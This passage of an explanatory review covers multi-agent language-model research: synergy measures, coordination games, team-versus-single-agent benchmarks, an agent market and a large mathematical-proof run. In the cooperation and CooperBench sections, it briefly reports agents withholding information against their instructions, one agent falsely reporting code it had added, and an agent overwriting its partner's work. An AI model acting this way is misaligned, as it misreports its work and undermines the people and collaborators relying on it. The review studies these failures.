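The table includes two harder cases, in which the two sources are again independent fair bits. All values are in bits and come from the minimum rule, which gives zero unique information in any of these cases.

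| Outcome | Information from both | From each alone | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the two bits differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both sources copy the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether at least one bit is 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| The pair of bits itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome "at least one bit is 1" is the repeated-attempts example again, with two agents that each have a 50% chance of success. They never communicate, but the rule still gives half a bit of synergy. Synergy describes how an outcome depends on several parts, which don't have to cooperate, as with the two coins in the exclusive-or example.

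The last row shows a flaw in the minimum rule. If one agent finds out whether revenue rose and another finds out whether costs rose, each holds 1 bit that the other lacks. These would naturally count as 2 bits of unique information, since the agents have only divided the work. But the minimum rule compares only the amount of information each agent has, not its content. It therefore counts the two bits as the same information and adds 1 bit of synergy to bring the total to 2.

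Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule doesn't suit every kind of data and that no rule is best for all purposes. They recommend testing software on simple cases with known answers, including all four in the table, and comparing at least two rules. In their appendix, they analyze a case equivalent to the third row using a stricter definition of synergy, which counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either source alone. This gives 0.31 bits of synergy instead of 0.5.

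### A score for larger groups

The number of parts in a full decomposition grows so fast that the calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents. Riedl and Rosas therefore describe a simpler score for larger groups. It uses a quantity V that describes the group as a whole, such as the size of its error, and compares how well V predicts its own later value with how well each agent predicts it:

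Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)]

If Ψ is positive, the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. That is evidence of synergy, but Riedl and Rosas warn that if those contributions are all close to zero, a positive Ψ may reflect only the behaviour of V.

A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose ten agents all hold the same bit, and that bit determines the group's next state. Each agent's state alone predicts 1 bit of the next state, and the whole group's state predicts the same 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Now add to the next state a second bit that depends on all ten agents jointly and that no agent can predict alone. The group has gained one bit of synergy, but its score rises only to −8. Groups whose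 agents share a lot of information, as copies of one model usually do, may have synergy even when their score is negative.

Researchers can instead take the agents two at a time, measure how much synergy each pair's present actions carry about the pair's next actions, and take the median over all pairs. This avoids having to choose V, but it can only detect synergy between two agents. Another problem is that the minimum rule would find synergy between two agents that never interact and always repeat their last action, because they have the same structure as the revenue and costs example. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the result with scrambled data that keeps each agent's habits but breaks the links between agents.

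Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This criterion is easier to test than the philosophers' definitions of weak emergence. The result still depends on what researchers treat as the parts, which outcome they choose, how far ahead they look, and which rule they use for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas provide a checklist for reporting these choices.

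### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these methods to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They could not communicate, see one another's guesses, or find out how many agents were playing.

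The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the total is 5 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 1, the total becomes 5 too high. If they all then lower their guesses by 1, the total is 5 too low again. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs. Groups of people solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas with names, occupations and personality traits. In the third, they had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Agents with personas differed more from one another in their behavior, and those that also had the instruction differed most.

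Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but only the groups told to think about others also showed clear alignment with the shared goal. In those groups, but not in the other two conditions, the guesses of any three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error.

The main result is that groups with more synergy and more redundancy were more likely to succeed (interaction = 0.24, p = 0.014), although neither predicted success by itself. According to Riedl, each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense for the game, because the agents have to respond to the same error but must not all respond in the same way.

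The evidence has weaknesses. Only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the main test for synergy at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. The strong overall result comes from pooling many weak results that lean in the same direction. Riedl also checked the pairwise results with the minimum rule, calling it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But in the equations above, a higher estimate of redundancy gives a higher estimate of synergy, so for two sources the minimum rule makes synergy look larger. Comparing the results with scrambled data reduces this problem but may not remove it.

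The experiment also does not establish that synergy causes success. Riedl assigned the instructions at random, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Another analysis suggested that the instruction to think about others helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game.

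Groups that received only the rules showed strong synergy but did not do significantly better than the others. A group can therefore have strong synergy and still fail. Its errors may depend on a complicated combination of its members' guesses, which would count as synergy about the errors but wouldn't help anyone correct them.

The groups were almost certainly no better at this game than a single agent would be, and Riedl does not claim they were. One agent with the same feedback could find any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the remaining range each time. The game is difficult only because the rules divide the answer among ten agents that can't talk. This makes it useful for studying coordination, but it gives no reason to use a group instead of a single agent.

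### A general factor across tasks

Even convincing synergy on one task would not show that a group was generally intelligent. Psychologists answered a similar question about people by giving them many different tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical method called factor analysis can summarise much of this pattern in a single number per person, which psychologists call general intelligence.

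In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. Their two studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. The second had 152 groups of two to five people. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. In tests of individuals, a single factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

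The factor also predicted how well groups did on a new task. In the first study, a group's score on the factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played draughts (checkers) against a computer. Across both studies, the factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the top member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when members shared the conversation more evenly.

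Woolley and colleagues call this factor collective intelligence, but a group could consistently outperform other groups and still do worse than its most able member working alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats research on the general factor and research on synergy as separate streams.

The factor is disputed. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found in *g versus c* that Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced it every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. Across the studies they could combine, the factor correlated only 0.26 with performance on further tasks. They judged that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

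*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for the collective intelligence factor in data from 1,356 groups. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it does not settle the doubts about independent replication. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of the factor, followed by its members' skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of groups and favoured a more complicated model with three factors arranged in a hierarchy.

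No one seems to have done an equivalent study of groups of language-model agents. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey, describes an earlier measure for artificial groups, the average reward a group earns across a set of test environments. That average doesn't show whether success on one task predicts success on another. Li and colleagues' Superminds Test also used several kinds of tasks, and found that agents on Moltbook did not outperform individual frontier models. But it examined only one society, and finding a general factor requires scores from many groups.

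Any such study would have to account for the strong general factor already found in individual models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Using a similar method, Woolley and colleagues found 31% and 35%. If researchers built some teams from strong models and others from weak ones, the strong teams would probably do better on everything, so a general factor would appear even if the agents gained nothing from working together. Researchers could avoid this by building many teams from the same models, varying how the agents communicate, and testing whether the factor predicts success on a new task better than the members' own scores do.

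Even then, the result would only show how teams compare with one another. A hundred teams that were all bad at office work could still produce a strong general factor if some were consistently less bad than others. To show the breadth that patchwork AGI requires, researchers would need to measure how many of people's routine tasks each team can complete.

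## When designed teams of agents beat a single agent

A designed team should outperform a single agent more easily than a self-organising crowd would, because someone has already decided what each agent does and how the agents share results. Such a team has three possible advantages. Its agents can follow several leads at once, while a single agent might use all its resources on the first. They can specialise, so each needs only the instructions, tools and documents for its own part of the job. They can also check one another's work, and an agent that didn't produce an answer may be quicker to notice errors in it.

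Coordination overhead, the computation and information that a team loses by communicating instead of working, works against all three. A single agent has a record of everything it has done so far, but a team member knows about the others' work only from their messages, and it spends part of its budget reading and answering them. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

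### A comparison with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to measure when the advantages outweigh the overhead. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the experiment with constant computing budgets mentioned in the previous section. (Its lead author, Yubin Kim, is not the Kim who studied conversation inside reasoning models.) The researchers compared five designs:

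- A single agent works alone, in one continuous sequence of steps.
- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task, checks the results and combines them. The other agents communicate only with the orchestrator.
- A decentralised team has nobody in charge. Every agent can message every other, and they debate for several rounds to reach agreement.
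- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

They tried each design with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

The table gives the single agent's average score and the change for two kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

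| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Typing commands to run a computer | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
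| Workbench | Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web search (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Across all teams and benchmarks the average change was −0.3%, but few individual results were close to it.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on separate parts of it without waiting for each other. In the records that Kim and colleagues examined, a single agent searched the news, then looked at company filings, and then followed one lead after another, but its research was too narrow. In a centralised team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

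PlanCraft tasks don't divide in this way, because each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on discussion that the task hardly needed.

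To equalise the budgets, the researchers gave a single agent more rounds of reasoning and each team member fewer. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes). But this total doesn't seem to include everything the teams wrote. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in all. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and the results where they did worse than a single agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

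### When one agent is already good enough

A team can improve on a single agent only where the single agent fails, but it pays the cost of coordination on every task. Teams should therefore help less as single agents get better. Kim and colleagues estimated where the benefit runs out by fitting a statistical model to their results. Leaving aside other costs in the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

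0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's score on the benchmark, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. Above that point, adding agents makes the predicted result worse.

This threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. This range alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

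The researchers call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that makes extra agents less useful as P rises does not pass their strictest statistical check, which accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The result that does pass is unsurprising: every design tends to score well where single agents score well.

Better support comes from the threshold's predictions on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which were correct about the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 cases (94%). However, each benchmark score is based on only 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The journal version describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

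The study's own results also include exceptions to the rule. Decentralised teams did better than single agents at office work, even though single agents already scored 62.9%. Independent agents did much worse than single agents at web search, where single agents scored only 31.8%, so a low single-agent score does not guarantee that a team will improve on it.

Whether a single agent passes the 45% threshold depends on the model as well as the task. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models at the end of 2026. Newer models will have passed 45% on more of these benchmarks, so the same teams probably help less on the same tasks. Teams are now more promising on harder tasks, where even the newest models usually fail.

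### How mistakes spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

These figures, including the factor of 17 for independent agents, estimate how much extra work coordination errors caused, based on the records of each run. They don't measure how many answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the failure rate was only 1.18 times as high. Kim and colleagues put the usual range for this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

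Checking did reduce errors, though. In a centralised team, the orchestrator sees each agent's work before using it and can catch a figure that contradicts another. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark or model, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. Designs in which agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare.

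More communication also created new kinds of mistakes, such as misread messages and two agents taking on the same job. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 doesn't show that a team needs an orchestrator, because the independent agents had no check, not even a vote. The researchers left checks out to isolate the effect of working in parallel. A majority vote or an automatic test might have stopped many of the same errors with much less computation. Error amplification alone also didn't predict success. It hurt performance more where single agents scored well, probably because a team's mistakes then spoil tasks that one agent would have completed.

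### What the measurements can predict

The full statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among combinations that the researchers held back while fitting it. A version that used only the AI model's capability, the number of tools the task involves and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of messages, overlap and errors added very little.

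The model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that considered only capability. That would help someone choose a design for a familiar kind of work. The model was much less reliable at predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

Adding benchmarks has already changed some of the conclusions. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) described 180 combinations across four benchmarks. In that set, the overhead of teamwork clearly did more harm on tasks with many tools. After the researchers added two more benchmarks, the pattern was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

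The study provides the least evidence about specialisation, because agents in a team usually shared one model and differed only in their instructions. In a small trial on web search, the researchers also mixed stronger and weaker models. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model, and decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above. But a weaker model isn't a specialist, so this trial doesn't show what a team of specialists could do.

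### An economy of specialists

A market offers one way to find out which specialists are useful without assigning every job in advance. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built one at Harvard with collaborators at MIT and elsewhere. All the agents use the same language model, which doesn't change. Each has its own instructions for when to act and what to do, a fixed bid, and a balance of virtual money. A task proceeds in steps:

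1. Each agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether its condition for acting applies.
2. Among those whose condition applies, the agent with the highest bid acts.
3. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it.
4. Whichever agent acts last collects the reward if the task succeeds.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3, a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor, who receives 4 from the verifier, so the planner and executor each make a profit of 1. The verifier receives 10, for a profit of 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 while the other two still make their profit. But a verifier that often accepts bad work will go bankrupt, and the executor will then lose a customer for that work. Over many tasks, the payments pass credit and blame back to the agents that acted earlier.

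Agents also pay rent, and the system removes any whose balance falls below zero. Some new agents are variations on the richest agent, and the others use a failed agent's instructions, revised to correct its mistakes. A new agent's bid is slightly above the highest competing bid, so it gets at least one chance to act. After training, the researchers freeze the population and test it on new tasks.

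Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process sets sensible prices. In a situation that keeps recurring, let V be the expected payoff of the best possible agent, and let ε be the largest amount by which a new agent can outbid its rivals. The highest bid among surviving agents ends up between V − ε and V. However, the proof assumes that a nearly ideal agent has some chance of appearing whenever there is room for one. That depends on the language model, which writes the instructions for the agents the market selects from.

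The table compares the economy with other systems on four kinds of task. For the last one, a lower number is better.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% (single agent) |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% (single agent) |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average, 5.0% best (agents that improve by sharing experience) |
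| Cost of moving data between computer networks | 673 | 657 | 930 (single agent that repeatedly revises a program) |

The headline result in mathematics comes from the best run, in which agents built on the model Llama 3.1 8B went from 15.9% to 57.0%, passing the single agent's 51.9%. The average run scored below the single agent. The starting score was low partly because the researchers limited each agent to between 64 and 256 tokens at a time. The single agent had no such limit, and its score had already been officially reported.

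The financial result is more favourable to the economy, whose agents could each use only one of the four available tools. But the test had only 20 tasks, so an average gain of 7.5 percentage points equals one and a half tasks.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without auctions, the average financial score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% without variations on successful agents, and to 26.0% without revised versions of failed ones. Rewriting instructions after success and failure therefore contributed much more than bidding did. A single agent could also rewrite its instructions this way, so a good part of the improvement may come from practice rather than from having a group.

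Qi and colleagues also tested the economy on a fifth task, designing how a computer chip should carry out calculations. They scored each design by multiplying its energy use by the time it took, so lower scores are better. A specialised method without language models scored 80.2, a single agent 43.1 and the economy 39.3. The single agent alone achieved about nine-tenths of the economy's improvement over the specialised method, so the group added about a tenth.

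The results on specialisation are mixed. When the researchers added an agent with access to every financial tool, its descendants multiplied briefly, but by the end only one generalist was left and the number of specialists had grown. In scientific research, though, one family of executors produced nine of the eleven successes in 40 training tasks. The division of labour became simpler because, over several generations, this family's instructions came to include checks that separate verifiers had previously done, such as substituting an answer back into the original equations.

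Nobody told the trained population which agent should act next, but people chose the initial roles, wrote the rules of the market and supplied tasks whose results could be scored. The order of the tasks also mattered. Mathematics training that went from easy problems to hard ones finished at about 57%, compared with about 47% for the reverse order. According to the Kempner Institute, the economies had only 10 to 17 agents, and the researchers have yet to compare them with a single model given the same computing budget.

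### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger team to solve one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it.

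The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems and directed the search at several points. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also suggested easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, the researchers replaced the model with a more thoroughly trained version.

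People also helped ideas spread between groups. Agents could message only others in their own group, but after a while the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. The run is therefore strong evidence of what AI agents can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence that a large population of them can direct itself.

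The agents also had human mathematics to build on. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a flow from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together reach infinite speed. But the force needed for the combination was no longer smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

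Credit for the more recent work is also disputed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later learned that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they reached that result first and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

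Quanta Magazine reported that the parties gave different accounts of their conversations, and that Buckmaster appeared to suggest OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's work. Buckmaster has not claimed to know that it did. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The dispute also makes it harder to tell how independent the agents were, since earlier human work could have reached them through training as well as through what they read.

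OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent, and having one agent do the same amount of work would be impractical. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would need about 100 years at the same speed. Finishing in four days clearly required parallel work, but agents can work in parallel without collaborating.

The agents seem to have put far more effort into working than into talking to each other. By the run's own figures, they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in solving Navier–Stokes, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens. A rare message can still be valuable if it contains an idea that the other agents need.

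The work also cost far more than the experiments with small teams. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million of that. The actual cost may have been quite different, because the agents used an unreleased model.

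### Separating collaboration from computation

In 2025, Anthropic described a multi-agent system it had built for research. Kim and colleagues cite that account for the finding that agents used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Some of the gain from such a system may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from collaboration.

Using more tokens doesn't guarantee better results. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a team of agents with a single agent on decisions for a simulated Mars rover. The team had separate agents for terrain, risk, equipment readings and mission planning, while the single agent received all the information at once. The team used far more tokens and took longer, but was slightly less accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance.

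In the equal-budget study, teams did best in financial analysis, where centralised teams scored 80.8% above a single agent. Independent agents, which never saw one another's work, scored 57% above it, so roughly 70% of the centralised teams' advantage came from covering more ground in parallel. The orchestrator's planning and checking contributed at most the remaining 30%, some of which may reflect the extra tokens that centralised teams seem to have used.

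Communication made more difference on web search. Independent agents scored 35% below a single agent, while decentralised teams, which could discuss what they found, scored 9.2% above it. Most of the gain from communication only made up for the loss caused by splitting up the work. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams had no advantage over a single agent once budgets were roughly equal, so teams are worth using only when a task divides well or when agents can catch one another's mistakes with little extra work.

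These results don't show how much collaboration contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. The benchmarks tested teams of at most nine agents on tasks that a single agent could often complete. A useful experiment would give 10,000 agents the same model, starting material and number of tokens, but prevent them from exchanging messages. A second version would allow messages within groups but leave out the ideas that people had Codex collect and pass on. If only the original arrangement found the proof, then both collaboration and people's part in it were essential.

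## Why capable agents often work badly together

People decided who did what in most of the teams described so far. A self-organising network has nobody to do this, so its agents must explain what they know, divide the work and keep their agreements without help. If these skills came automatically with individual ability, each generation of better models would make such a network more likely. Researchers can test this by giving a task to one agent and then splitting the same task between two.

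### Two halves of a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 32 models on mazes of six squares by six. Two copies of the same model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both incomplete maps. It also had to combine them, so if the pairs did worse, it was because they had to do this through conversation.

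The score measures progress towards the goal. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. Nearly every model scored lower with a copy of itself than alone. Distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones, had the largest drops.

Some failures began with a small misunderstanding. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row then column without saying so, while the second used column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. The second agent then reported a wall where the first had a clear path. Two maps of the same maze should not conflict, but the first agent accepted the wall and apologised.

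A good opening message prevented much of this. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one typical opening, o3 set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When the weaker model opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over, both weaker models they tried scored higher. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

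The remedy is only partial, because mixed pairs still did worse than two copies of o3. But it suggests that weaker models can follow a good convention more easily than establish one. If so, how well agents work together in a network with nobody in charge may depend heavily on which one speaks first.

### When helping costs nothing

The maze agents shared a goal but misunderstood each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents will help each other at all when communication is much easier. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with different pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that submits a finished task earns money for it, but every agent is instructed to maximise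 the group's total revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit finished tasks immediately. A program that follows it completes about 204 tasks. Agents using o3 completed 34, or 17% of that, while agents using the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance in the game was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, but o3's result shows that a capable model can be a poor teammate.

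A low score could mean that agents wouldn't help, or that they didn't know how to get help and use it. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time. In one version, a program sent all the right requests and the agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggests they were unwilling to help. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests they were unable to get help and use it.

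The researchers also tried two remedies in the ordinary game. One stated the best policy in the instructions, and the other gave the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece it shared. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of the best possible result, and the last two are changes relative to the ordinary game.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | With explicit policy | With bonus |
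|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64.4% | +20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +5.9% | −4.7% |
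| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |

o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its agents did almost perfectly when a program answered their requests, but very badly when they had to answer each other's. Of the notes they wrote before acting, 39.3% explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. In the ordinary game, o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. At that rate, a task that needs four answers would get all of them only 13% of the time, so even moderate withholding can leave most such tasks unfinished.

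The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that incentives help unwilling models and explicit instructions help those that lack skill, but their results fit this only loosely. GPT-5 mini looks unwilling by their test, yet it gained more from the explicit policy than from the bonus. The policy also addresses unwillingness, because it orders agents to send information on request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had trouble asking and submitting, gained only 20.6% from the policy.

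The o3-mini result is harder to explain. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, but their score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests. If they were simply unwilling, they should have done badly in both versions. The program may have sent more requests than the agents could handle well, in which case this version measures more than willingness.

### Two programmers and one program

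Software development is a more practical test, because people already use agents for it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study of coding agents mentioned earlier, has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to separate copies of the same program. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

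Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on roughly 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing coordinating where to edit from coordinating what to build. Agents that named exact files and lines avoided each other's edits, but they could still build features that didn't work together. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

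To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted them into three groups:

- Expectation (42%): an agent has heard its partner's plan but works as if the partner weren't carrying it out.
- Commitment (32%): an agent doesn't do what it promised, or promises something its partner cannot check. One agent reported that it had added a piece of code, which was missing after the merge.
- Communication (26%): the agents fail to exchange something important. Often one asks a direct question and gets no answer.

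Three-quarters of these failures therefore happened after an agent had announced a plan or made a promise. For example, in an exchange that Stanford HAI published, one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and overwrote the first agent's code.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this. Developers train models to distrust statements they cannot verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But when agents work on separate copies, each has to trust what its partner says about the other copy. In rare cases, pairs worked well together without being told how. They divided the roles, claimed particular lines or settled on one of two proposals.

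### What standard training leaves out

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026), a position paper, offers a more general explanation. It argues that standard training contains no other agents that respond to the model. Developers first train a model on a fixed collection of text, then improve it against a fixed reward model (a program that scores its answers), and finally measure it on fixed benchmarks. The text includes many conversations, but nobody in them reacts to what the model does.

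In the usual mathematics of learning by trial and error, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ stays the same whatever strategy π the learner adopts. Other agents notice the learner's strategy and change their behaviour, so a learner among them faces a different function, P_π, which depends on π.

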